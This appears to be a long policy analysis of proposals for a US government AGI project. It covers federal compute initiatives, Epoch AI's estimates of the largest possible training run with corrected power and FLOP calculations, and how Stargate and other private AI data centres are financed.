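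Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the rating would come close to giving the government command over any resource it thought necessary for AGI. He accepted that it wouldn't allow the government to seize private assets, but he expected the government to have first claim on every chip Nvidia sells and every chip already in the cloud companies' American data centres.

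Ball's claim about installed chips is probably right for those that cloud companies rent out, since the rules cover services as well as goods. It is less certain for a laboratory's private cluster. A company may refuse a rated order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or share it sold. If this rule applied to computing capacity, a laboratory that trains only its own models could refuse, while SpaceXAI, which shares Colossus 2 with other companies, would have to accept orders up to the share it rents out. But the rule was written for factory goods, and officials and courts might interpret it differently for computing.

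Another difficulty is that the commission wanted a rating for items across a whole industry, whereas ratings attach to orders for an approved programme. All DX orders have equal priority, so if every AI company could place them, AI companies would get ahead of electric utilities and car makers, but only delivery dates would separate their orders from one another. The rating would help a single project against other AI developers only if those developers didn't have it. It would then serve mainly to concentrate new chips and equipment with one buyer.

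### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The published report offers little support for this claim. Ball could find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" in its nearly 800 pages only in the recommendation itself.

The commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes a large Chinese effort in AI. China's government adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 it announced a programme to spread AI through the economy. The city of Beijing subsidises companies that buy Chinese-made AI chips. The commission also cites an estimate that state-led investment in the Chinese chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion.

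All this is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and stop depending on foreign chips. It isn't evidence of a programme to build AGI, because those investments cover the whole chip industry and the plans are largely about using AI in business, government and the military. The chapter's account of Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, is evidence that China can run a crash programme, but not that it has started one for AGI.

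The commission may have known more than it published. It received classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex. A secret Chinese project might also leave few public traces. But Congress would have had to defend the spending in public, and the public case was weak. The chapter also shows signs of haste, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a model that never existed.

Ball suspected that some of the authors had inserted the recommendation as a test of public reaction. He based this partly on the odd phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", but the version on the commission's website has "surpass". Kuiken's account of raising the idea with his colleagues fits Ball's suspicion that it began with a few people, though the commissioners accepted it unanimously.

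The commission judged that the United States led in total compute, cloud services and AI models, and it cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. American companies had built that lead without a national project. In the same chapter, it attributed some of China's difficulties to inefficiencies in the country's state-directed system, which is in tension with the commission's call for a state programme. The commission could reasonably reply that contracts with private companies would avoid some of those inefficiencies.

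Kuiken argued that the United States shouldn't wait for such evidence. He told Axios that the country should assume China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't rely on US intelligence agencies for a warning. His colleague Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about weak regulation. Asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks to confront but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

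The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to confirm Kuiken's warning in January 2025, when it released a model much closer to the leading American models than many people had expected. Such surprises are a reason to prepare, but they aren't enough to determine how much Congress should spend or on what. DeepSeek surprised people partly because it had done so well with limited compute, so its success is a weak argument for a programme that would mainly buy more compute. Better intelligence and tighter export controls would also be forms of insurance, and Schriver himself connected DeepSeek with export controls.

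Ball had a deeper objection to the comparison with the atomic bomb, because he thought AGI might be more like electricity, which armies depend on but no country would pursue through a single secret project. He also doubted that the United States would win a contest between governments, and quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and gather its chips there. The commission had also not explained who would choose between the companies' technical approaches, or whether their foreign employees could take part.

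Some of Ball's doubts now look mistaken. In 2024 he questioned whether anyone would need clusters costing $100 billion, and companies have since built gigawatt sites and planned larger ones. But they have used mostly private money, which makes it harder for the commission to answer his question about what the government would add.

### What Washington did instead

When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in February 2025, Congress was busy with the budget. The federal measures that followed came mainly from the White House. They handle compute in different ways, and building AGI is not the stated goal of any of them.

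| Measure | What it does with compute | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (January 2025, since revoked) | Would have helped companies build on federal land | Training frontier models in the United States |
| Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) | Helps companies build by easing permits | More large data centres |
| Energy Department sites (2025) | Helps companies build by offering land | More data centres and power plants |
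| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Builds some public machines and coordinates access to others | Scientific discovery |
| National Compute (2026) | Pools access to chips with many owners | Computing for researchers |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Coordinates policy only | American leadership in AI |

### Federal land for private clusters

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 in his last days in office. He told the defense and energy departments to each find at least three sites that companies could lease for data centres able to train models near or beyond the state of the art. The companies would pay for the data centres and for enough new clean power to match their use. Biden wanted construction to begin by January 2026 and the sites to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027. He also attached security conditions to the leases.

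Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318. He kept the offer of federal land but dropped the clean-power requirement, and told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. A data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power can qualify. These changes are close to the deregulation Aschenbrenner had asked for. Trump also asked the Department of Commerce to organise loans, grants and tax incentives. Neither president claimed the right to decide what companies would run on the chips, so both orders promote building compute but do not consolidate it.

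The Energy Department proposed 16 sites in April 2025 and chose four in July: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four have land and power connections, and several have a long history of nuclear energy work. The government leases the land to companies, which own the clusters and the models.

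Commercial clusters could create security risks at such sites, even though the sites already have fences and armed guards. Oak Ridge stores highly enriched uranium for weapons, and Savannah River processes tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear warheads. A large data centre would bring construction crews, foreign-made equipment and a steady flow of contractors closer to that work, many of them without security clearances. It would also put two valuable targets in one place, so an attack or accident at one might shut both. Fences also don't stop a thief from copying model weights over the network that a commercial cluster needs to serve its customers.

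Building a data centre far from a site's secret work would reduce the risk to that work. Savannah River covers about 310 square miles, so a data centre there could have its own entrance and network, miles from the weapons work. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013 and has less to protect. But a cluster that far away would also benefit less from the guards around the secret work. The site would then mainly offer land and electricity, which a company could find elsewhere.

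### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose is quite different from the one the commission proposed. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes an effort to speed up scientific discovery by connecting the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data with AI systems. The effort includes some construction, notably two new computing systems at Oak Ridge, Discovery and Lux. The department's nuclear weapons agency is to work on classified AI.

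The Genesis Mission expanded in July 2026, when other agencies joined with a combined commitment of more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Defense was on course to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027. The programme's list of scientific problems grew from 26 to 33 and now includes using AI agents to design weapons components faster. Japan became the first foreign partner, and the two governments each promised $500 million over five years, according to *Mỹ công bố danh mục 278 dự án đầu tiên* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

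Only part of that money is for compute. The National Science Foundation, for example, is spending more than $400 million on test beds for experiments and $100 million on datasets. Even if all $5 billion went on chips and buildings, it would be about a seventh of Epoch AI's $35.8 billion estimate for Colossus 2.

On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* gives the amounts: $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, $100 million each from AMP and Emerald AI, and $50 million each from Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron.

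These pledges are credits and software access rather than cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House didn't say how the companies had valued them, how agencies would share them or how long they would last. Amazon's credits are spread over three years. A rough calculation gives the scale. If researchers could spend the whole $2.4 billion on renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, they would get:

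$$\frac{\$2.4 \times 10^{9}}{\$2 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}} \approx 137{,}000 \text{ H100s for one year}$$

That is less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and over three years it would be about 46,000 chips at a time. This is a lot of compute for university and government scientists but a small amount for a frontier training run.

Genesis also disperses compute rather than consolidating it, because the companies lend a small part of their capacity to scientists working on hundreds of separate projects. Under the commission's plan, the government would have directed the companies' output towards one goal. The Energy Department announced 278 team awards in the summer of 2026, and FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that companies took part in more of them than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did.

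The closest thing to pooled compute is National Compute, a platform that the Russian technology site ixbt.com describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). It combines capacity from laboratory clusters and cloud companies, on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Researchers can buy as much capacity as a task requires, reserve large blocks, or connect their own machines. The platform offers $100 million in credits, the same amount AMP pledged, so AMP may be running it rather than a federal agency.

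National Compute aims to gather 2 gigawatts of compute by 2030 and has reserved 750 megawatts so far. The target is more than Colossus 2 draws today, but National Compute is a marketplace spread over many owners rather than a single cluster. Its chips differ in type, its sites lack fast links to one another, and other users would have to give up their reservations before one project could use all of it.

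### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has no compute to distribute, and the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it won't operate as a research laboratory. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. They are also to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

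The name makes the Force sound more like an AGI project than it is. Five days before announcing it, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A federal goal of leading the world in "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean only leading in AI. In the same order, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, he asked officials to propose a federal definition of the term, and they could choose one that refers to AI beyond human ability.

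Clayton shares the commission's main premise. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*. The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play. It could recommend a larger role in that report.

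## Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run a US project could make

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could complete a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of. An earlier Epoch analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, had found that a run of this size would likely be possible by 2030 without a national project. Aschenbrenner, who predicted a national project, and the congressional commission, which asked for one, did not calculate how large a run it could make.

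Epoch AI defines a national project as one that the government starts, that pools private compute, and that spends on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It doesn't recommend or predict such a project. It assumes that money and political support are plentiful and looks for physical limits, making one estimate of the compute from the money and another from the supply of chips.

### What the money would buy

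Berg and Ho use a figure of $244 billion a year, which is Apollo's peak share of GDP (0.8%) applied to the current US economy. The Manhattan Project's peak share (0.4%) would be about $122 billion. Aschenbrenner gave 0.4% for both programmes. The Apollo figures probably differ because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's funding, some of which paid for other things. With Aschenbrenner's share, the project would get half as much compute.

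| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending | $244 billion a year for three years |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 |
| Computation per dollar, compared with the first year | 1, then 1.3, then 1.69 |
| Speed per dollar in the first year | $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per second, in 16-bit numbers |
| Gain from using 8-bit numbers | 2 |
| Share of full speed achieved | 0.4 |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ seconds |

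Multiplied together, these give:

$$0.8 \times 3.99 \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 2 \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

The speed per dollar implies a price of about $45,000 per H100, close to the $50,000 Aschenbrenner used. Three years of spending would buy roughly 17 million H100-equivalents.

The assumption that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year now looks too cautious. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that it has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Using that rate raises the result to $1.4 \times 10^{29}$.

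The schedule is a bigger problem. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, with its chips already installed. That is only a little over two years after the analysis was published, so the third year's money would arrive too late. Two years of spending would pay for about $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

### What pooling the chips would give

The second estimate assumes no new spending and uses the AI hardware already in the United States, which Berg and Ho value at about $99 billion. They multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024 by the US share of world AI compute, and depreciated the hardware evenly over four years. The figure can be closely reproduced from Epoch AI's data, which lists that revenue as $47.5 billion and $115.3 billion for the two nearest financial years. Taking 75% of each, and depreciating the first by a year and a half and the second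 by half a year, leaves $98 billion.

Berg and Ho then extend Nvidia's revenue trend, which adds about $230 billion of American hardware a year on average. They get a total of about 27 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the size of the largest 2028 cluster in Aschenbrenner's table. At their prices, the existing hardware is equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Three years of purchases add about 26 million if the 30% annual improvement applies from the first year, so their total is about right.

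Their next step doesn't follow. They say that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's full speed in 8-bit numbers as $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 40% of that:

$$(2.7 \times 10^{7}) \times (1.979 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

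To reach $3 \times 10^{29}$, the chips would have to run at 65% of full speed, or the run would have to last about 160 days. The mistake matters little, because the headline figure of $2 \times 10^{29}$ is close to the corrected result.

### Pooling versus new spending

A national project could both pool existing chips and buy more, but most of the gain comes from pooling. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest developer 4 to 5 times as much compute, even if it kept using the same share of its chips for its biggest run. Training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so this equals about a year of progress. They expect the whole project to gain about two years.

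Federal money would contribute less than the comparison with Apollo suggests. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year is roughly what American buyers would spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway. If federal money replaced private spending, the country would have the same number of chips. If it were added to private spending and factories could fill the orders, purchases would about double, an increase that fourfold annual growth would produce in half a year.

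Because the estimate includes no new money, the second year must come from giving nearly every chip to one training run, when companies normally use only part of their chips for a single run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving around one billion users. OpenAI and the other companies would have to stop both for 100 days.

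Newer data support the factor of 4 to 5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the most compute of any frontier developer in December 2025, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind used 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Combining the compute of all five would have given a project 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total. Taking every working AI chip in the United States would have given it roughly 5 to 7 times OpenAI's total, depending on how long new chips take to install.

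The government would only have to deal with a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

The gain from consolidation may shrink, though, because the market is already concentrating some compute in the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share would double to 40% in two and a half years. If one of them then held slightly more than half of their combined compute, all the chips in the United States would provide only about three times as much compute as that company had.

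### The US share of world compute

Berg and Ho assume that the United States keeps its share of the world's AI compute, and so far it has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in its dataset of large AI machines and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measures ownership rather than location and finds that Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the total, a share that has fallen over time.

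The customs estimate implies that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. But a race between two projects depends on how much compute each country can put into one project. For China, a ten per cent share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI was using. If China had pooled all its chips, it would therefore have roughly matched the best-supplied American laboratory. This is a better argument for consolidation than the two years of progress, but it assumes that China could make its scattered and dissimilar chips work together, which is at least as hard there as in the United States.

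### The 7.4-gigawatt figure

Berg and Ho test the hardest case for supplying electricity, in which the whole run takes place on one site. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They start from the server power and cooling overhead given earlier, then allow for a 40% annual gain in energy efficiency and for chips running at 40% of full speed.

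If every chip were an H100, the site would need:

$$(2.7 \times 10^{7}) \times \frac{10.2 \text{ kW}}{8} \times 1.1 \approx 38 \text{ GW}$$

Newer chips reduce the power requirement. If those shipped in 2025, 2026 and 2027 are one, two and three years of improvement ahead of the H100, it falls by half, to about 19 gigawatts. That figure must be multiplied by 0.4 to reach 7.4 gigawatts, so Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic uses 40% of its maximum power.

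A chip running at 40% utilization draws well over 40% of its full power. The 40% measures useful arithmetic against a theoretical maximum, and much of the shortfall is time spent moving data, when the memory, the network and most of the processor still draw power. If the chips draw nearly full power, the requirement is $7.4 / 0.4 = 18.5$ gigawatts, more than three times New York City's average power demand. Real servers tend to run somewhat below their rating, so the true figure could be a few gigawatts lower.

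Other estimates are much closer to 18.5 gigawatts than to 7.4. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. That is 1.4 kilowatts for each 700-watt H100, the same as Berg and Ho's figure before they multiply by 0.4. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that this much compute needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need over 18 gigawatts.

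The correction matters if the cluster is built at a single site. Berg and Ho thought that the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 could power the cluster alone. Alternatively, the government could expand a site already under construction, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from nearby plants. They calculated that this would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At the corrected demand of 18.5 gigawatts, the new gas plants would supply less than half of the power needed, and the project would have to take about 10% of Texas's capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's, which is enough for residents to notice. The cost of the plants would rise from about $8 billion to $20 billion, which is still small compared with the cost of the chips.

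For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts of power in 2030. Spreading a training run over existing data centres avoids most of the difficulty of supplying that power, because their chips already have electricity.

### War, prices and trial runs

Chip supply has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Sales have since been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, buyers would receive about 33 million more in 2026, and the US total would have passed 27 million in the third quarter, more than a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected. Their forecast was low partly because they counted only Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia now supplies just over 60% of AI compute.

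This weakens one of Berg and Ho's own caveats, that the political will for a national project might come from a war over Taiwan, which could also stop Nvidia from delivering the chips. A war in 2027 would no longer prevent a run of this size, because enough chips would already be in the country. It would still hurt later runs, as well as China's economy, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the US economy to disruptions in chip supply.

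Epoch AI also acknowledges that its estimate ignores the effect of a project's demand on prices, an omission that has become more serious in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, so private companies have already passed both historical benchmarks. Hourly chip rental prices have risen about 30% this year, according to Epoch AI. The think tank IFP describes supply as inelastic, meaning that higher prices lead to few extra chips, and cites reports that Nvidia shifted factory capacity from one chip to another to meet American demand. Spending another $244 billion a year would therefore take chips from other buyers or raise prices for everyone, at least until manufacturers had built more factories.

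Their last caveat is that the project would need time for trial runs. Developers normally test a method on smaller models before a large run, and Berg and Ho suggest that this work helps to explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, also argues for such experiments in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A project might first try runs of $5 \times 10^{27}$ and $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which together would take about a month of computing on 27 million H100-equivalents. Finding and fixing problems could take much longer, and extra chips would help only partly.

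### Could it still happen by the end of 2027?

A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP needs about 29 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. If sales keep growing at the same rate, the United States will have received about 60 million by the middle of 2027. The project would need about half of them working together by late September.

The project couldn't do this training run on one site. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have about an eighth of the required compute, and Epoch AI finds that even a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the project would have to link a great many existing sites. The 86 that Epoch AI was tracking worldwide in September 2026 held only 44% of the world's AI compute. Nobody has publicly reported a frontier run on anything like that scale, and the government hasn't started a project or claimed the chips. The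 chips will probably exist in time, but the project now looks very unlikely to meet the date.

Without a project, a run of the same size would come later, though perhaps not much later. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, slightly below the estimate Egan cited. If the record grew fivefold a year after Grok 4's release, in line with the trend since 2020, it would reach about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP by the end of 2027 and $2 \times 10^{29}$ in spring 2029.

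That trend may already have ended. A year after Grok 4's release, no known training run had used more compute than it did, though companies disclose little about their recent models and one may have made a larger run in secret. A shortage of chips can't fully explain this, because Colossus 2 could now perform about $10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, 20 times as much as Grok 4 took. Transformer reports that the leading companies have been using much of their compute for experiments on better training methods, and that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A national project with 29 million H100-equivalents would face the same choice, and might well decide against using them all for one run.

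## Stargate and the choice between private capital and public money

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The venture planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The plan was on the scale of a national AGI project but involved no federal money or control.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for financing, and OpenAI for operations. Oracle, a software and cloud company, and MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, were the other founding investors. The partners promised to start spending $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, replied within hours that they didn't have the money. Trump offered to speed up the project but not to fund it. He also said the developers would build power plants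 at the data centres, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

### Who owns Stargate

Stargate has turned out to be more a name for many separate deals than a single fund, and OpenAI is usually the tenant. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings on a campus run by Lancium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle leases the site, installs Nvidia chips there and sells the computing power to OpenAI.

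Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. VoltaGrid received a permit in November 2026 to power it with 620 gas engines (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Oracle will own the chips at a site in New Mexico, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own and operate a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio that OpenAI has leased for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

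Of these four campuses, only Abilene was running in late 2026. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, and Oracle calls the site nearly complete, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. A data centre with Abilene's 824 megawatts of computing equipment would cost about $31 billion at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, or 6% of the promised $500 billion. The partners have also spent money on the unfinished sites.

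OpenAI nevertheless says it has met its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts of American capacity. The figure counts capacity under contract, including 2 gigawatts from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Contracts can fall through. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts after financing talks failed. Electricity for the extra buildings was also about a year away, and better chips would have been on sale by then.

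OpenAI has also lowered its overall plans for compute spending to about $600 billion by 2030, after earlier speaking of $1.4 trillion by 2033, according to ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*. The cut is smaller than it looks because the periods differ. Counting from 2026, average spending falls from about $175 billion to $120 billion a year.

Gas power has taken longer and cost more than the two years and $1,000 per kilowatt that Aschenbrenner assumed. Cleanview reports that waiting times for combined-cycle turbines have reached seven years, so Crusoe bought 29 smaller turbines based on jet engines. In Ohio, SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant, which will cost $3,300 per kilowatt if it supplies the whole 10 gigawatts.

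### Past Manhattan and Apollo

Stargate is a small part of the total. The *Financial Times* counted about $410 billion of capital expenditure (capex) by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025, and about $725 billion planned for 2026. Capex is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres, chips and power plants. Those sums are 1.3% and 2.3% of US GDP, which is roughly $31 trillion. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, and spending on Apollo at 0.8%.

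Some of this capex pays for warehouses and for data centres abroad. Even so, the four companies would pass the Apollo benchmark in 2026 if just over a third of the money went to AI in the United States. Epoch AI's narrower measure for early 2026 also suggests that they would pass it. They would have needed 60% in 2025, so it is less certain that they passed it that year. But the Manhattan Project had one purpose, whereas these companies compete with one another and use many of their chips to serve customers.

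The four companies' spending plans for 2026 also exceed Aschenbrenner's forecast for the whole world, though his forecast counts only AI. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The four companies' capex was set to grow by 77% in 2026, and would have to grow by 66% a year after that to reach $2 trillion in 2028.

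His forecast depended on revenue. He extrapolated that a large company such as Microsoft or Google could be selling AI at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Anthropic, a much younger company, reached $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. At that pace it would pass $100 billion around the end of the year.

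Aschenbrenner showed that investment on this scale has precedents. British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of a year's GDP, and telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. Both booms ended in crashes that ruined many investors, but others used the track and cable for decades. AI chips would lose most of their value within a few years, so a country that overbuilt would be left with less.

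### Who loses if demand falls

The way a company pays for a cluster decides who takes the loss if customers don't come.

| Route | How it works | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Retained profits | A company spends its own earnings | Its shareholders |
| Bonds | A company borrows on its general credit | Its shareholders, then the bondholders |
| Leases | A tenant pays rent to the site's owner | The tenant, then the owner if the tenant leaves |
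| Chip-backed loans | The lender can seize the chips | The borrower, then the lender |
| Share sales | Investors buy part of the company | Old and new shareholders |
| Foreign state funds | A foreign government's fund invests | The foreign state |
| Federal loans or guarantees | The government lends, or promises to repay other lenders | The borrower's shareholders, then taxpayers |
| Tax credits | The government gives up tax worth part of the cost | Taxpayers pay their part regardless, and the company loses the rest |
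| Advance purchase | The government commits to buying computing before it exists | Taxpayers, up to the sum committed |
| Appropriations | Congress pays for the cluster | Taxpayers |

Retained profits are the most reliable source of funding because no lender can demand them back. The largest technology companies could pay for most of their early AI spending from profits, but Oracle can't. It has taken on more than $100 billion of debt for Stargate, according to Tom's Hardware, and was spending more cash than it earned in early 2026. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* reports that in November Oracle sold $10 billion of shares and borrowed another $10 billion at 7% to 8.5% interest. Oracle now says it has all the financing its OpenAI contract requires.

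That contract is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, or $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine*. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its bondholders. Oracle has tried to avoid the same risk in other deals. Most of its recent contracts require customers to pay in advance, supply their own chips or accept similar terms.

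A lease protects an owner only while it binds the tenant. According to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, an investment blog, Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month until 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first months. If the figures are right, the price of about $100,000 per chip each year would cover the hardware within a year, so SpaceX can accept the short notice. Few owners could rely on such prices lasting.

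In Ohio, Nvidia has taken on much of the risk by backing the first 4.25 gigawatts with its own credit. If OpenAI abandons the lease, nobody else takes it and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover the loss, up to $105 billion. The guarantee's weakness is that OpenAI would be most likely to leave when demand for AI had fallen, which is also when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips.

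Chip-backed loans have a similar flaw. In 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion, partly secured by chips. Suppose a lender lends $70 against $100 of chips, repaid evenly over five years. After one year the borrower owes $56. If the chips lose a quarter of their value each year, they are worth $75, and the loan looks safe. But if rental prices also fall by 40%, the chips are worth $45, less than the debt, and every lender with the same security may be trying to sell at once.

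### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic chose to raise money by selling shares, so it never has to repay it. Its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record. The debut raised about $91.6 billion before fees, including shares the banks bought under an option, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares. The total of nearly $118 billion is close to what the United States would spend in a year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

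The seven buyers include the companies that sell Anthropic its computing. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia put in $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC put in the rest of the group's money. Some of that money will return to them as orders from Anthropic, so a fall in demand would reduce both their sales and the value of their shares. But the seven supplied less than a quarter of the total, and outside investors supplied most of the remainder.

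Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The share sale covers about 13% of the total, so customers, lenders or future shareholders will have to provide the rest.

### What a $1 trillion cluster would have to earn

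A simple calculation shows how much revenue this spending needs. Take a cluster that costs $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner thought that chips and networking made up a bit over 60% of the price, so assume $600 billion for them and $400 billion for buildings and power plants that last 20 years. Assume that investors want a return of 8% a year, within the range of Oracle's latest debt. The level yearly payment that recovers a cost $P$ over $n$ years at a rate $r$ is:

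$$A = \frac{P \times r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

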